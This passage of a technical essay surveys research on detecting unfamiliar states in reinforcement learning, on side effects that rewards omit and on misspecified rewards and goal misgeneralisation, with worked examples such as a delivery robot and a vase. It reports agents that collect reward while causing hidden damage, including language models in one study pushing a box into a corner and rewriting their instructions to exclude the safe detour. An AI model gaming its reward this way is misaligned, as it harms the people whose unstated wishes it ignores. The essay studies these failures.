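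Researchers have already used behavioural distances for other purposes to measure how far an agent is from its experience. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pseudometric Learning* (Dadashi, Rezaeifar et al., 2021) introduces PLOFF, a method for agents that learn from a fixed dataset. These agents tend to overestimate the value of actions the data don't cover, so PLOFF gives them a bonus for staying close to the data. It computes the distance from a state and action to the nearest pair in the dataset, much as N(s) does for states, and the bonus shrinks exponentially as this distance grows.

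PLOFF's distance between two state-action pairs is

d((s, a), (t, b)) = |r(s, a) − r(t, b)| + γ · E[d((s′, u), (t′, u))],

where s′ and t′ are the next states and u is an action drawn uniformly at random, the same for both. The method assumes deterministic transitions. Drawing u at random has an advantage for distractors, because the policy's own habits, which can separate two posters in a policy-dependent metric, have no influence on this distance.

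On benchmark datasets, where 100 means expert performance, PLOFF averaged 48.0 for locomotion and 45.0 for hand manipulation. The same learning algorithm scored 7.3 and −0.6 without the bonus, and 47.0 and 43.2 with a bonus based on Euclidean distance. Rewarding the agent for staying near the data therefore raised scores substantially, but the choice of distance made little difference. These tasks use numerical states without distractors, so the behavioural distance had little to filter out. Dadashi and colleagues expect Euclidean distance to do poorly on camera images, but didn't test this.

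They also warn that with very sparse rewards or poor coverage, the learned distance may conflate different states and actions. In a grid world with a single rewarding state, states far from the reward ended up close together. For example, if the delivery robot chooses at random between staying, going straight and going around, it moves on two times out of three. With γ = 0.9, the goal is then about 0.95 from the neighbouring cell, when distances are averaged over the next action. Each further cell multiplies the distance by 0.857, so in a corridor of 30 cells, the far end would be only about 0.011 from the goal. A detector using this distance would raise few false alarms there, but only because it would raise few alarms of any kind.

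Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric*, try to prevent this collapse. Their method, TEB, replaces rewards with draws from a learned normal distribution whose standard deviation σ can't fall below a set minimum. The reward term becomes the expected absolute difference between two draws. If both draws have the same mean and σ, this equals 2σ/√π, or about 1.13σ, so it stays positive even if the agent never receives a reward. With σ = 0.1, each step contributes about 0.113, and with γ = 0.9 the contributions sum to about 1.13 over the recursion.

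This preserves a scale for the distances but doesn't by itself show which states differ. If all rewards are zero and the predictor is equally uncertain everywhere, the recursion puts every pair of states 1.13 apart, including cell 1 with a red poster and cell 1 with a blue one, and even a state paired with itself. The distances help tell states apart only where the predicted rewards or their uncertainty vary from state to state.

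TEB uses its metric to encourage exploration. It measures the distance Φ(s) from a state to an anchor, computed as an average over a batch of experience, and gives the agent a bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for moving from s to s′. Bonuses of this form leave the optimal policy unchanged. In six robot-manipulation tasks with camera images, visual distractions and sparse rewards, TEB outperformed the other methods tested, with best success rates of 87.9 per cent at pulling a stick and 98.4 per cent at pushing an object back. In a maze without rewards, it visited 87 per cent of the area, compared with 71 per cent for the best alternative.

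The maze result has no bearing on visual distractors, because the agent received coordinates and Liang and colleagues didn't train an encoder on the metric there. The manipulation tasks are more relevant, since an agent attracted by irrelevant visual changes would waste its exploration. But a useful exploration bonus may not make a good alarm, because it only has to lead the agent in a productive direction on average, whereas an alarm has to be right about the current state. Distance from an average state also differs from distance to the nearest experience. The end of a corridor can be far from the average even if a robot has visited it a thousand times.

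### Raising the alarm when costs rise

Another way to ignore harmless changes is to wait until performance gets worse. Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, train a policy together with an upper bound B on its expected cost in environments like those of its training. The robot then works in n new environments, and one version of their detector raises the alarm if

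average cost − √(ln(1/δ′) / (2n)) > B.

The square-root term allows for bad luck and shrinks as n grows. The parameter δ′ is part of the permitted error rate, and the rest covers the chance that B is wrong.

One of the researchers' robots was an arm trained to grasp mugs, with a cost of 1 for a failed grasp and 0 for a success. Its bound was 0.1, and the permitted false-alarm rate was 5 per cent, which leaves δ′ = 0.04. A single failure can't trigger the alarm, because the allowance for n = 1 is greater than 1. After two failures in a row, the average cost minus the allowance is 1 − 0.897 = 0.103, just above the bound. When the researchers replaced the mugs with bowls, the detector raised the alarm after four objects in simulation and three with a real arm.

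Farid and colleagues also compared their detectors with two common ones based on a network's confidence, using a simulated drone that had to avoid obstacles. All the detectors performed similarly on changes that made the task harder, but only the confidence-based ones also reacted to changes that made no difference to the task. This is direct evidence that tying an alarm to the task can prevent false alarms, though the alarm here uses observed costs rather than a distance between states.

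However, the robot must incur those costs before the test can raise an alarm, because the test evaluates a group of environments only after the robot has finished working in them. An agent therefore can't use it to decide whether to ask before its next action. If the cost included broken vases, with the same bound and error rate, the robot would have to break at least two before the alarm went off. If the cost left them out, the robot could keep breaking them without setting it off. A behavioural distance can at least give a score before the agent acts, provided the encoder extrapolates well.

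### How benchmarks score a detector that ignores posters

Research on detecting unfamiliar conditions in reinforcement learning often divides them into sensory anomalies, which alter what the agent perceives (a new poster), and semantic anomalies, which alter how its surroundings behave (a wet floor). But a faulty position sensor is also a sensory anomaly, and it could send a robot into a wall. The division therefore doesn't separate distractors from hazards, and a benchmark that counts every altered observation as an anomaly penalises a detector for ignoring harmless changes.

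Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) give a recent example of such a test in *OOD-RL-Bench*. They fit eight detectors to 30 normal flights of a simulated lunar lander, then test them on nine kinds of anomaly, with 20 flights for each. Each flight lasts up to 500 steps, and in the test flights the anomaly starts at step 166. Some anomalies add noise to the readings, set some readings to zero or delay them. Others make the engine controls stick or change how strongly the lander moves.

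The main measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the probability that a step after the onset scores higher than a step from a normal flight. A perfect detector gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5. Mittag and colleagues take both sets of scores from the same time steps, because some scores drift during a normal flight. One detector that had seemed good at telling late steps from early ones dropped to 0.539 under this comparison. A group of learned models that predict the lander's next state had the best average, 0.874, followed by a detector based on statistics of recent readings, at 0.839. The best score was 0.999 for noisy readings, but 0.636 for a change in dynamics that occurred only when the main engine fired.

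The benchmark labels every step from the onset of an anomaly as anomalous, whether or not the anomaly affects the landing. For five of the nine anomalies, the researchers altered the recorded readings after the flight, so the policy never received them. These anomalies aren't distractors, because a lander that received such readings in flight could well crash. The lander's eight readings describe only its position, motion and contact with the ground, so the benchmark contains no purely visual change on which to test a behavioural metric.

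The same labelling rule would, however, lower the score of a detector that correctly ignored backgrounds. If a tenth anomaly changed only the scenery in a camera image, a detector that ignored it would give the same scores before and after, for an AUROC of 0.5. If its average on the other nine was 0.874, its new average would be 0.837. A detector that averaged 0.839 on those nine and reacts to every new background would get 1 on the added test and rise to 0.855. This would reverse the ranking and put first the detector that would call the mentor about posters. Labelling changes by their effect on cost, as Farid and colleagues do, would avoid this, but the cost would have to include any side effects that people care about.

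### Counting the requests

None of these experiments includes an agent that asks a mentor for help. They measure returns, denoising factors, success rates, maze coverage and the accuracy of alarms. Trinh and colleagues did count requests in CoinRun, but they used uncertainty scores and Deep SVDD rather than a behavioural distance. The claim that a behavioural score would reduce needless requests is therefore an inference from how encoders and detectors behave in other settings. It is fairly plausible when rewards are frequent and the training backgrounds are varied, but much less plausible when the agent has seen only one background.

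A direct test would give the same agent three different encoders: one trained to reconstruct images, one trained by self-prediction and one trained on a behavioural metric. Without the self-predictive encoder, researchers might again credit the metric with filtering it didn't cause. They would set each encoder's threshold so that the agent asked for help equally often on familiar backgrounds, then introduce new backgrounds and count the requests in states where the agent would have acted acceptably without help. The test would also need some real hazards, because otherwise an agent whose encoder had collapsed completely would get the best score by never asking for help.

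## Side effects that the training reward does not mention

Any such test should include side effects among its hazards, because they are the hazards a behavioural metric is most likely to miss. A side effect is a change that the agent causes and people care about, but that the training reward leaves out, such as the delivery robot's broken vase.

### Where the idea comes from

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water is in its path, the robot will probably knock it over. An objective that covers only one aspect of a large environment can make an agent indifferent to everything else, so the agent may do serious damage for even a tiny gain on the task. Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be harmful on average, because people have usually arranged their surroundings to suit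 themselves.

They link the difficulty to the frame problem, an old AI puzzle about how to state efficiently what an action leaves unchanged. Three years later, *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a test environment for side effects and still called avoiding them a "large and unsolved problem".

A later paper, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020), puts more weight on what the agent doesn't know. It defines negative side effects as undesired effects that occur in addition to the intended ones. In one of its examples, a self-driving car splashes pedestrians because driving fast through puddles saves the most time and the car's model doesn't include people's dislike of being splashed.

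On this account, side effects can occur even when the objective matches what users want. Self-driving cars in Boston stopped for seagulls that wouldn't leave the road, because the cars lacked the information that edging forward would startle the birds. That delay lowers a reward for fast travel, but splashing pedestrians doesn't. A behavioural metric has trouble only with omissions that, like the splashing, don't affect the reward.

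### Why the vase drops out with the poster

The earlier proof for the poster relied on noise that the agent does not influence. The vase is different because the robot can break it.

*CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) trains a model that sorts the content of camera images by whether it responds to the agent's actions and whether it helps predict the reward. The poster and the vase are both irrelevant to the reward, but only the vase is controllable. A bisimulation metric distinguishes features only by their relevance to the reward, as the following proof shows. In the proof, (1, whole) is the state with the robot in cell 1 and the vase intact, and the poster is left out.

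1. At the start all distances are zero, so any two states with the robot in the same cell have distance zero.
2. Suppose that this still holds after n passes of the calculation. In the next pass, the reward term for (1, whole) and (1, broken) is zero whatever the action, because the reward depends only on the cell and the action.
3. Staying leaves the robot in (1, whole) or (1, broken). Going around takes it to (2, whole) or (2, broken). Going straight takes it to (2, broken) from both states, since it breaks the vase if the vase is still whole. In each case the two next states have the robot in the same cell, so by step 2 their distance is zero.
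4. The same reasoning covers cell 2 and the goal, where no action changes the vase.
5. The distance therefore stays zero after n + 1 passes, hence after any number of passes, and also in the limit.

The proof needs the vase to have no influence on the reward or on the robot's next position, but the robot can influence the vase. More generally, suppose a state has two parts, u and w, and the reward and the probabilities of the next u depend only on the current u and the action. Then w can change in any way, including in response to the agent. The pairing from the poster proof still works if we change it to draw each next w from its own distribution, given the next u that both states share.

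Rescaling the metric doesn't help, because states at distance zero stay at distance zero. The original version by Ferns and colleagues allows different weights on the reward term and the next-state term, and the natural choice of 1 − γ and γ shrinks every distance by the same factor.

Researchers usually present this invariance as an advantage. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) describes a dish-cleaning task in which a bisimulation relation keeps the positions and dirtiness of the dishes and ignores the wallpaper. By the same definition, it would also ignore a scratched worktop. In *Switching Attention in Time-Varying Environments via Bayesian Inference of Abstractions* (2022), the abstraction keeps one person's position relative to a robot and drops the position of a second person, who affects neither the reward nor the first person's movements.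 Errors in locating the second person then can't reduce the robot's performance. But performance here is measured by reward, and the second person would presumably want the robot to know where they are.

CausalDreamer keeps this information because its four groups of features must together reconstruct the image. But it computes every group from the whole image, so it could store the vase in the wrong group, along with the background. Jha and colleagues test the separation between groups by changing only the background, which is more like adding a new poster than breaking a vase.

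### How an old permission breaks a new vase

The zero distance undermines Plaut and colleagues' algorithm, which lets the agent act alone only if the mentor took the same action in a nearby state. Suppose the robot first reaches cell 1 when the vase there is already broken. It asks for help, and the mentor goes straight because there is nothing left to protect. The robot stores (1, broken) with the action "straight".

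Someone replaces the vase overnight. The next morning the robot is in (1, whole), and its background learning method proposes going straight. The robot looks for the nearest stored state in which the mentor went straight and finds (1, broken) at distance zero. Zero is below any positive threshold, so the robot doesn't ask, and it breaks the new vase.

The mentor gave good advice, and the robot followed the algorithm correctly. What failed was local generalisation, the assumption that advice for one state is nearly as safe in a similar one. Count a broken vase as irreparable harm, so that in (1, whole) the probability of avoiding it is 1 for going around and 0 for going straight. The mentor would go around in (1, whole) and straight in (1, broken). The inequality then requires

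|1 − 0| ≤ L · 0,

which no constant L can satisfy.

Having the mentor also show the robot how to go around an intact vase may not help. The robot then has one stored state at distance zero that permits going straight and another that permits going around, so the distance test allows both and the background method has to choose. If that method receives only the encoder's output, it has been given conflicting actions for what looks like a single state. If it receives the full image, it may learn to go around, but then the distance test does nothing to protect the vase.

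The formal guarantee is therefore weaker without local generalisation. With the settings Plaut and colleagues choose, the limit on the number of wrong actions grows like T^(1/(2n+2)), ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. For a million steps in two dimensions, that is about 10. Local generalisation limits the harm from each wrong action to about ε, which is 0.01 here, so the total harm is at most about 0.1 and shrinks as T grows. Without local generalisation, a wrong action can break a vase, which counts as a harm of 1, so the limit on total harm is about 10 and rises with T.

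A trained encoder will rarely collapse the two states to a distance of exactly zero, but a near-collapse is almost as bad. If the encoder puts them 0.001 apart, the inequality holds with L = 1,000. With ε = 0.01, the guaranteed limit on the harm from one mistake is Lε = 10, which is useless because that harm can't exceed 1 anyway.

### When the damage affects the reward

The metric does separate the two states if the broken vase interferes with deliveries. Suppose broken glass in cell 1 immobilises any robot standing there, whatever action it takes. A robot that goes straight past an intact vase still gets away, leaving broken glass behind it.

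From (1, broken) the robot can now never earn a reward, so this state is equivalent to the goal, where no further reward is available either. From (1, whole), moving on earns nothing at first but leads to cell 2, where moving on earns 1. Cell 2 is therefore at distance 1 from the immobilised state, and

d((1, whole), (1, broken)) = 0 + 0.9 · 1 = 0.9.

Staying again contributes less. With any threshold below 0.9, the robot no longer applies the mentor's permission to go straight when the vase is broken to the case where it is intact, so it asks. In cell 2 the distance between "whole" and "broken" is still zero, because the robot has already passed the glass and can't go back.

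The increase from 0 to 0.9 reflects lost deliveries, and it would be the same for a cheap vase and a priceless one. It also shrinks as the loss becomes less likely or further away. If the glass has only a 1 per cent chance of permanently trapping the robot when it tries to leave cell 1, the distance is 0.009. If the glass always traps the robot but lies at the start of a 30-cell corridor, the distance is 0.9²⁹, or about 0.047, so a detector with a threshold of 0.05 would miss both cases.

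Saisubramanian and colleagues make a related distinction in their classification of side effects. They note that side effects are relatively easy to identify when they stop an agent from completing its task, but that the agent can often complete it despite the damage. A behavioural metric likewise mainly detects damage that hurts the agent's performance, which designers are most likely to find anyway.

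### New is not the same as harmful

The choice of distance may be why the vase was missed, and a generic score might have caught it. This depends on whether the feature affects later reward and whether it occurred in training. The table assumes exact distances and a plain novelty score.

| Feature | Affects later reward | Occurred in training | Generic score | Behavioural score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
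| Glass that traps the robot, seen before | yes | yes | zero | zero |
| Glass that traps the robot, seen for the first time | yes | no | positive | positive |
| A vase the robot broke daily in training | no | yes | zero | zero |
| A new kind of vase | no | no | positive | zero |

The objection is correct for the new kind of vase. It looks different from anything the robot has seen, so a generic score can trigger a request if the threshold is low enough. But the robot may then also stop for new posters.

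The objection fails for the vase that the robot broke every day, because the state (1, whole) is already in the set of experiences. Its distance from itself is zero whether the distance uses pixels, reconstruction features or rewards, so a plain novelty score can't flag it at any positive threshold. The trap that the robot has seen before also scores zero, but this matters less because the lost deliveries have given the robot a reason to avoid it.

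Plaut and colleagues' stricter test can do better here, because the vases that the robot broke on its own don't count. Suppose the nearest approval for going straight is for (1, broken), and the images of the two states differ in 1 per cent of their pixels. The robot will ask if it uses a generic distance with a threshold of 0.5 per cent. With a behavioural metric, the distance is again zero, so the robot doesn't ask.

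Research on side effects often involves harm that is present throughout training. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small puzzle in which a box blocks the agent's way to a goal. The agent gets 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point per step. A second score, hidden from the agent, also subtracts 10 points if the box ends up in a corner, where it is permanently stuck. The box is part of the task from the start, so an agent trained on this puzzle has no reason to find the box unfamiliar. Across the paper's suite of puzzles, two standard learning agents became good at collecting the visible reward but did badly on the hidden score wherever it differed from that reward.

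Unlike the vase, the box can affect later reward, because it acts as a wall when it can't move. A bisimulation metric therefore doesn't merge all the box's positions. But its distances reflect how the box changes the agent's route to the goal, and don't directly measure whether anyone can move the box back.

Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, gave this puzzle to two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. After every three attempts, each model reviewed the results and rewrote its instructions. When they saw only the reward, both models pushed the box straight into the corner and ended with a median visible score of 45 and a hidden score of 35. The safe detour has visible and hidden scores of 43, so the damaging route earns 2 more visible points. One set of rewritten instructions told the agent never to move away from the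 goal, which rules out the detour.

When Gallego added an unexplained warning after each dangerous step, the median hidden score of both models rose to 43. Experience of the task was evidently not enough, and the models needed information from outside the reward. The warnings also had to be fairly reliable. In tests with Claude, false warnings on 10 per cent or more of the safe steps brought the hidden score back down to 35. The models received a description of the grid and its mechanics that never mentioned safety, so they had little chance to use what they may know about fragile objects in ordinary rooms.

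Leike and colleagues use the two scores to separate two kinds of safety problem. In a robustness problem, the visible reward is what the designer wants, and the difficulty may be that conditions have changed since training. In a specification problem, the reward leaves out something the designer wants. Novelty detection is suited to changed conditions, but it helps with an incomplete reward only when the omission involves something unfamiliar.

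Saisubramanian and colleagues mention a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea that caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor, a problem that emerged only after the product reached Asia. If the developers had tested the cleaner only in homes where people sleep in raised beds, a person on the floor would have been both new to the cleaner and at risk from it.

The same side effect can also be good for one party and bad for another, as Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Be Considerate*. In their simulated workshop, an agent may carry a tool long after it has finished with it. This does no harm if nobody else needs the tool, but it delays anyone who does. The agent may look exactly the same in both cases, so no distance computed from its appearance can distinguish them.

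### Adding the missing features to the reward

Designers could respond by subtracting 0.5 from the reward for breaking the vase. Going straight then reduces the reward by 0.5 if the vase is intact but not if it is already broken, and both cases lead to equivalent states. The distance between (1, whole) and (1, broken) becomes 0.5, so a permission to go straight no longer carries over at thresholds below 0.5. Training also teaches the robot to go around the vase, because from cell 1 going around is now worth 0.9, compared with 0.4 for going straight.

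This solves the problem for vases, but Amodei and colleagues point out that a robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls. Leike and colleagues call listing all such constraints labour-intensive and brittle. The list might be partly reusable, since knocking over furniture is bad whether a robot is painting or cleaning. Penalties on an agent's overall impact are meant to avoid the need for a list, but they require a measure of impact that includes the state of the vase.

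Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare rewards to contracts, which economists and lawyers have long regarded as unavoidably incomplete. Even a seemingly clear contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas for $200 doesn't specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. Rewards have gaps for similar reasons. Designers can't think of every circumstance, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield put negative side effects in this category. Designers may also decide that more detail isn't worth the effort, or find that no known technique can implement what they want. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the same argument to language models.

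Saisubramanian and colleagues warn that redesigning the reward after deployment can make the agent worse at its task or introduce new risks, so the new reward needs exhaustive testing before anyone uses it. Users also differ in which side effects they mind, and designers may have to weigh side effects against task performance when the two are measured in different units, such as pedestrians splashed and minutes saved.

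Designers still have reason to include the features they already know about. A penalty for breaking common household objects, for example, would prevent a good deal of damage. But the mentor is most useful for harms the designers did not anticipate, because recognising harm in a particular case is easier than listing every harm in advance. Gallego makes this point about human reviewers, who can mark a push as dangerous without being able to explain which directions are safe.

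Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that contracts often rely on a similar arrangement. The parties leave gaps on purpose and expect a court to fill them later, when more is known. A mentor can fill gaps in a reward the same way, but only if the robot raises them, just as a court can rule only on disputes brought before it. A robot that measures novelty by the written reward has no reason to ask about the vase, because the reward omits the vase and the distance is therefore zero.

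## Wrong or ambiguous objectives that look familiar

A reward can leave something out, as with the vase, or give something the wrong value. In both cases the objective is misspecified, meaning that the training reward differs from what the designer wants. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) discusses this problem alongside goal misgeneralisation, in which the reward is correct but the agent learns a different goal that earned just as much reward in training, and pursues that goal in new situations. The same agent can have both problems.

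A detector that uses a behavioural metric can fail in two separate ways. If the reward is wrong, the exact metric is wrong too, and a better encoder only approximates the wrong distances more closely. Even if the reward is right, and the exact metric therefore separates states that call for different behaviour, the encoder has to learn those distances from data that may never show the difference.

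### The written reward as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagine an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot to reach a target across grass and dirt. She trains a perception system to recognise the terrain, then writes a reward for reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass. In use, the robot comes across lava, which Alice never considered. The perception system gives the lava a meaningless label, so the reward computed from that label is arbitrary and the robot may drive straight in.

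Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot should treat Alice's reward as evidence of what she wants, not as a definition of it. The evidence comes from the world where she tested the robot, which had no lava. A reward that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour there as the reward she wrote, so she could have meant either.

To turn this into a calculation, they describe a path ξ by its feature totals φ(ξ), such as the number of steps on dirt and on grass. A reward is a list of weights w, and the path earns w·φ(ξ). Let w̃ be the weights Alice wrote, w* the weights she really wants, and M̃ the training world. Let φ̃ be the average feature totals of a robot that pursues w̃ in M̃. The model assumes that Alice is more likely to write a reward if the resulting behaviour serves her real wishes:

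P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · w*·φ̃).

The number β describes how good she is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the probability that some candidate w is what she wants:

P(w* = w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · w·φ̃) / Z(w).

Here P(w) is the candidate's probability before the robot sees Alice's reward. The candidate becomes more credible if the robot's training behaviour scores well under it. Z(w) sums the same exponential over every reward Alice could have written, so the candidate becomes less credible if another of those rewards would have led to behaviour that scores better under the candidate.

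Suppose that in training the robot crosses eight dirt cells and one grass cell on average and reaches one target. With weights of 0.1 for dirt, −0.2 for grass and 1 for the target, this behaviour scores 0.8 − 0.2 + 1 = 1.6. The score and Z(w) are the same whether lava has a weight of 0, −10 or +10, because no path in the training world touches lava. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the robot therefore learns nothing about the lava weight from Alice's reward. It does learn something about grass, because if Alice had liked grass, she could have written a reward that sent the robot across more of it.

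Computing Z(w) exactly would mean solving a planning problem for every reward Alice might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it either by using a random sample of rewards, or by treating Alice's reward as if it were β demonstrations by an expert with feature totals φ̃ and inferring her wishes from those demonstrations.

The posterior protects the robot only if its planner accounts for uncertainty, because maximising the expected reward means trusting the average of the candidates. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates this with a method that infers rewards from demonstrations. In its grid world, the agent knows nearly all the rewards, but its prior for one tile has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10. An agent that plans with the posterior's mean reward crosses the tile, because it values that route at 8.0 and the detour at 5.2.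 If it plans with the mean minus two standard deviations, the value of crossing drops to 2.7 and it takes the detour.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a planner that is cautious in a similar way. It draws a set of candidate rewards from the posterior and chooses the path with the best worst-case score. Taking the worst case separately at each step worked better than taking it over the whole path. They suspect this is because a single candidate then has to capture the danger of only one terrain type rather than all of them.

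### Crossing Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a grid where the robot moves in four directions. The training map is 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. The test map is 5 per cent lava, 66.5 per cent dirt and 28.5 per cent grass. They measured the share of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell.

In one of the simpler experiments, which give the robot direct indicators of the terrain, two sensors always agree during training. In the test, one sensor registers lava as grass and the other registers it as a target. If Alice's reward relies on the sensor that registers lava as a target, a robot that takes the reward literally heads for the lava. The cautious robot treats a reward based on the other sensor as equally likely, so it goes to a target that both sensors recognise. A behavioural metric computed from Alice's reward would not help here, because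 it would also treat the lava as a target.

The harder experiments remove the lava indicator. Each terrain type produces observations of 50 numbers, drawn from its own normal distribution. Alice wants to assign a reward of 1 to the target, 0.1 to dirt and −0.2 to grass. She can fit a linear formula that predicts the reward from the 50 numbers, using 1,000 examples of the known terrain. Or she can train a classifier that labels each cell as dirt, grass or target, and attach the rewards to the labels.

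The cautious robot avoided lava more reliably than the literal one. When the reward was a formula applied to the raw observations, the results were much like those of the simpler experiments, even though nobody had told the robot that lava existed. Matching the average rewards of three terrain types places only about three constraints on the 50 weights, so many sets of weights give the known terrain the same average rewards but give lava different ones.

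With the classifier, avoiding lava was much harder for every method. The literal robot did worse because the classifier had a fair chance of labelling at least one lava cell as a target. If each lava cell had a 10 per cent chance of getting that label and the map had 20 of them, the chance of at least one such error would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. The cautious robot did worse because it reasoned from the behaviour of a robot that had planned using the labels. Labelling is non-linear, so the cautious robot had to find a linear reward on the raw numbers that matched this behaviour while also working out how uncertain that reward was.

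### Lava that counts as dirt

Suppose the classifier labels one lava cell as dirt, the reward depends on the cell the robot occupies, and lava damages the robot without stopping it. Suppose also that the robot is standing on the mislabelled cell in two states that differ only in whether the cell is really lava or dirt. Under the written reward, the robot gets 0.1 in both states, and the same actions earn the same rewards afterwards. The bisimulation metric therefore puts the states at distance zero, as it did with the broken and the whole vase.

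Now let the intended reward for lava be −10. The two rewards differ by 10.1 for every action. When the robot steps onto a neighbouring cell, the immediate rewards are equal again, but it can still step back. Write d for the distance between the states with the robot on the disputed cell and d′ for the distance with the robot next to it. With γ = 0.9,

d = 10.1 + 0.9 · d′ and d′ = 0.9 · d,

so d = 10.1/0.19, or about 53.2, and d′ is about 47.8.

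The novelty score depends on the nearest experience, which might be some other state. But no lava-free cell has a reward below −0.2, so stepping onto lava earns at least 9.8 less than stepping onto any cell the robot has met. A state next to lava is therefore at least 0.9 · 9.8, or about 8.8, away from every lava-free state. With the intended reward and any threshold below 8.8, the robot would ask for help before touching the lava. With the written reward, it would not ask at any positive threshold once it had experienced the matching dirt state.

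The linear formula on raw observations instead gives lava an arbitrary reward, which will rarely be exactly 0.1. If the reward is 0.4, the same calculation gives a distance of 0.3/0.19, or about 1.6, between the two states. The metric then separates lava from dirt by accident, and the size of the gap is unrelated to the danger. A classifier that outputs a single label removes even this gap, because it must give lava exactly the reward of some known terrain.

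In this respect the classifier resembles a collapsed encoder. If a robot received only the labels, no reasoning about Alice's wishes could help it avoid this cell, because every reward defined on the labels treats the cell as dirt. The Lavaland robot still had the 50 numbers when it inferred her wishes, so it did worse but hadn't lost all the information that separates lava from dirt. The causes also differ, because a classifier that calls lava dirt has made an error on an unfamiliar input, while a bisimulation metric that merges the two is correct for the reward it was given. Lavaland suggests that a robot should check whether its reward is in doubt before compressing its observations, but it doesn't test a behavioural metric.

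The method requires the true reward to be among the candidates, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider only linear ones. If a camera recorded terrain as amounts of red, green and blue, probably no linear formula would express what Alice wants. To infer the reward, the robot must also solve planning problems explicitly, which takes a lot of computation in larger worlds. A cautious robot also avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold.

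### Wrong about something familiar

Lava was new in the test, so a sensitive generic score might have caught it. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) describes a wrong reward that involves nothing new. Alice wants an assistant to buy cheap flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. Her first reward counts only the price, and the assistant picks a $6 flight with a stopover. After she adds a penalty of 5 for each stop, it picks the $7 nonstop flight she wanted, and she considers the job done. She has forgotten to penalise overnight flights, because the assistant never wrongly chose one.

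Suppose the assistant must later choose between two nonstop flights, one overnight for $6 and one by day for $8. The written reward gives −6 and −8, so the assistant books the overnight flight. Alice's own values are −9 and −8, so she would prefer the day flight. Overnight flights were among the options in training, so this one would look familiar to a detector, whether it compares flights by their descriptions or by the written reward.

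Inverse reward design alone can't resolve the ambiguity, since Alice's reward shows only which behaviour she considers best in training. Mindermann and colleagues therefore ask her to choose between rewards that lead to inferior flights. If she chooses a reward that selects the $8 daytime flight over one that selects the $6 overnight flight, the assistant learns that she dislikes flying overnight. In simulations with 20 questions per experiment, this method gave better results in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five questions, even when the small sets of rewards on offer were chosen at random.

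*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) extends the questioning to features that first appear after training. The agent groups the environments it meets into batches, asks about each batch and carries its updated beliefs over to the next, planning cautiously in the meantime. In grid worlds, it adapted quickly to new features and outperformed the earlier methods. Such questions can correct the reward itself, which no encoder trained on that reward can do.

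### A correct reward that permits a rival goal

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) distinguishes learning the wrong goal from losing competence. In one experiment, an agent has to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and during training it can follow an expert that knows the order. When the researchers turn the agent's view upside down, it gets stuck. When they replace the expert with a partner that takes the wrong order, the agent still navigates the obstacles skilfully but follows the partner, even though it can observe the resulting negative rewards. Only the second case is goal misgeneralisation, because the agent keeps its skills but uses them for an unintended goal.

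*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines training as ambiguous between two objectives if both have the same optimal policies in every training situation. But misgeneralisation doesn't require complete ambiguity. In another example from Shah and colleagues, an agent earns reward for apples and loses it when a monster catches it, while shields offer protection. An agent trained on 25-step episodes, when monsters are nearly always around, keeps collecting too many shields in 200-step episodes after most of the monsters have gone. It had eaten apples in training and had never received a reward for a shield, so its training rewards did distinguish apples from shields. An agent trained on 100-step episodes had seen periods without monsters and behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

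In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) show that training can accept an agent that pursues the wrong goal if that goal rarely conflicts with the true one. Suppose returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the true goal and a rival goal conflict in a share α of the training environments. An agent that pursues the rival goal loses at most 1 in each of those environments and nothing in the others, so its average loss is at most α. If training accepts any policy whose average return is within ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε, it can accept this agent's policy.

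With α and ε both at 0.01, the training loss is at most 0.01. If the goals conflict in 90 per cent of levels after deployment, and pursuing the rival goal can produce a loss above 0.5 in each, the theorem allows an average loss above 0.45. An encoder can have the same problem, because its training loss is also an average, and ignoring a feature that matters in one level in a hundred may barely raise that average.

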